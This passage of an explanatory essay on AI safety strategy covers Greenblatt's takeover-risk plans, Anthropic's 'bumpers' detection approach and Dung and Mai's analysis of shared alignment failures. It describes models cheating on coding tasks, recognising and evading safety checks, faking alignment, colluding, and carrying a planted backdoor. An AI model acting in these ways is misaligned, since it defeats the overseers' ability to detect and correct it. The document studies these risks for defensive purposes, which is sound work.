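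| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this provides for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

A company with a six-month lead can spend several of those months on safety without letting a rival overtake it. In Plan C, the company would use its lead to prepare to hand management of further AI development and safety work to AI systems. Greenblatt expects this handoff to be quick and possibly "janky". In Plan D, the team would use the company's models to do what safety research it could and try to prepare a plausibly safe handoff. In Plan E, the priority would be to create more political will.

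Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D. He also recommends an international agreement as a co-author of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which is consistent with thinking that most other work should prepare for worlds without one.

Suppose a donor is choosing between funding a deep theory of alignment that would take about ten years to finish and a cheap test for hidden goals that a small team could use immediately. In the table below, the 7% and the 75% come from Greenblatt, and the other figures are illustrative.

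| Plan | Chance of this situation | Takeover risk | Points the theory takes off the risk | Points the test takes off the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0 | 2 |
| D | 40% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| E | 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The theory lowers the overall risk by 0.05 × 4 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.3 percentage points. The test lowers it by about 1.3 points, of which 1.2 come from Plans C and D. A donor who considers only Plan A, because nothing less seems good enough, will choose the theory. This would be the right choice if Plan A were more than about 27% likely and the other plans were proportionally less likely.

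No project can reduce the risk by more than 7 points under Plan A. Plan E leaves far more risk to remove, but hardly anyone would use the research. Plans C and D still leave a lot of risk, and someone inside a company would be willing to act on the results. This also explains why Greenblatt emphasises the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

Political work can be worth as much as technical research in the same calculation. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points, so the test is worth about as much as moving two points. But political will may not account for the whole difference between the 75% risk under Plan E and the 7% risk under Plan A. Governments that can cooperate on AI may also be better at managing it in other ways, so persuading less capable governments to sign an agreement might achieve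 less.

### Putting up bumpers

A company with a lead of a few months can't wait for a complete theory of alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes to rely on trial and error, with enough safeguards to catch the errors. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The process has four steps:

1. Train the model with existing methods.
2. At several points in training, look for signs of misalignment with many different methods. Researchers might examine the model's internal features or prompt it to drop its usual role as an assistant.
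3. If a warning sign appears, find the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again.
4. When no warning signs remain, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If new signs appear, go back to step 3.

If the model keeps failing in the same way, Anthropic would change its plans and try to explain why alignment seems so difficult.

The proposal assumes that this process will probably produce a model without warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. Anthropic gives an early example from its own work. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that they were cheating on coding tasks to get a better score, and partly fixed this by changing the training.

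Anthropic doesn't expect any one method to be reliable, but it thinks about half a dozen good ones could together catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability. If each of six checks misses one such model in five and their errors are independent, all six will miss only one in 15,625. But if one misaligned model in a hundred can recognise tests and behave well throughout them, the six checks together will miss about 1%, and adding a seventh that the model can also recognise will hardly help.

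A 1% miss rate may or may not be good enough, depending on how often training produces a misaligned model. Let m be the chance that an attempt does so and f the chance that the checks miss it. If the checks never reject an aligned model and the company keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

mf / (mf + 1 − m)

With f at 1%, this is about 1% if half of all attempts produce misaligned models, and about 50% if 99% of them do. Two people can therefore agree on how good the checks are but disagree about whether a model that passes them is safe to use. Someone who agrees with Soares will expect m to be high for very capable AI.

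The formula also assumes that f stays the same from one attempt to the next. Anthropic warns that f may rise, because a company that keeps adjusting its training to pass the same checks may select for a model that can evade them. It thinks a full set of excellent checks might keep working through thousands of adjustments, but that a company with only two or three checks could be unlucky and get a model that evades them after only a few.

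Anthropic's evidence that misalignment is detectable was encouraging but limited. In a trial under relatively favourable conditions, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment. Anthropic also reported seeing almost no naturally misaligned models that thorough testing could not have caught. But this record includes only cases that somebody eventually noticed, so a model that evaded every test would be missing from it. Both observations date from 2025, and each new generation of models has to be tested again.

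The proposal also recommends that researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that evades them. Success would show the company that its checks are inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing once AI is much better than people at reasoning. It hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems of about human-expert ability will be doing much of the safety research. The bumpers may therefore help most by making the harder step more likely to succeed. Even if that research can't produce a general method, the bumpers will still prevent some harm from earlier systems.

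### Do alignment methods fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques to see which conditions would defeat several at once. They relied on theoretical arguments and published research, without running new experiments, and call the analysis exploratory. Four of the techniques show most of the pattern:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
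- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed type of system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

The table shows whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition.

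| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept higher costs or weaker performance | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude with one another | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
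| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two other cheap techniques, using feedback from AI and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, have all the weaknesses of human feedback and are also vulnerable to collusion. In the seventh technique, iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI to solve, then train a stronger AI on the results. It is expensive but otherwise looks fairly robust, although Dung and Mai are inconsistent about deception and collusion. They mark it as vulnerable to neither in their table but write in their text that it may be prone to both.

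They conclude that relying only on the cheap techniques is very risky. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI, since private companies are unlikely to accept the cost. They also suggest that AI companies should find out whether debate can be added to their current training. Debate and representation engineering look like a good combination because dangerous generalisation is the only problem that clearly defeats both.

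But even one shared weakness can greatly limit how much a second technique helps. Suppose dangerous generalisation is 30% likely, the other conditions are each 10% likely and independent, and a condition always defeats the techniques vulnerable to it. If we leave aside the unclear entries, representation engineering alone fails 37% of the time. Adding debate lowers this only to about 32%, because both techniques fail whenever models generalise dangerously.

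Now suppose the backup is Scientist AI instead, and there is an 80% chance that developers refuse to pay for it. On its own, it fails far more often than debate, which fails 54% of the time. But the chance that both Scientist AI and representation engineering fail is 80% of 37%, or about 30%, slightly less than with debate. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons.

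The table also includes Soares's hard part, divided between sudden jumps in capability and dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai think dangerous generalisation could defeat six of the seven techniques. So someone can accept portfolio reasoning and still share much of Soares's pessimism, on the grounds that most of the techniques could fail for the same reason.

Counting weaknesses has limits, because a "yes" shows only that a technique might fail, and one likely condition can matter more than five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety tests, which make up most of Anthropic's bumpers. Their results are therefore a reason to check whether the bumpers share weaknesses, but don't show that they do.

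There is some experimental evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. The backdoor could remain even after training that combined human feedback, examples of good behaviour, and prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. But the researchers added the backdoor on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce such a problem by accident.

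Developers could measure shared failures more directly by running every check on the same set of deliberately misaligned models and recording which ones each check misses. If two checks mostly miss the same models, the second adds very little. This test would be most useful if different teams built the models in different ways, since checks can look independent on one kind of misaligned model and fail together on another.
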